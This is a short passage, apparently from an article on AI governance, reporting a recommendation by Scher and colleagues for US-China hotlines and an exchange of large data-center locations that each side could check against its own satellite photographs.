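Scher and colleagues recommend some early steps that would not need a treaty, such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials and an exchange of the locations of large data centers. The exchange would reveal little about the biggest sites, many of which satellites have already found. But it would give each government a first chance to compare the other's list with its own satellite photographs.
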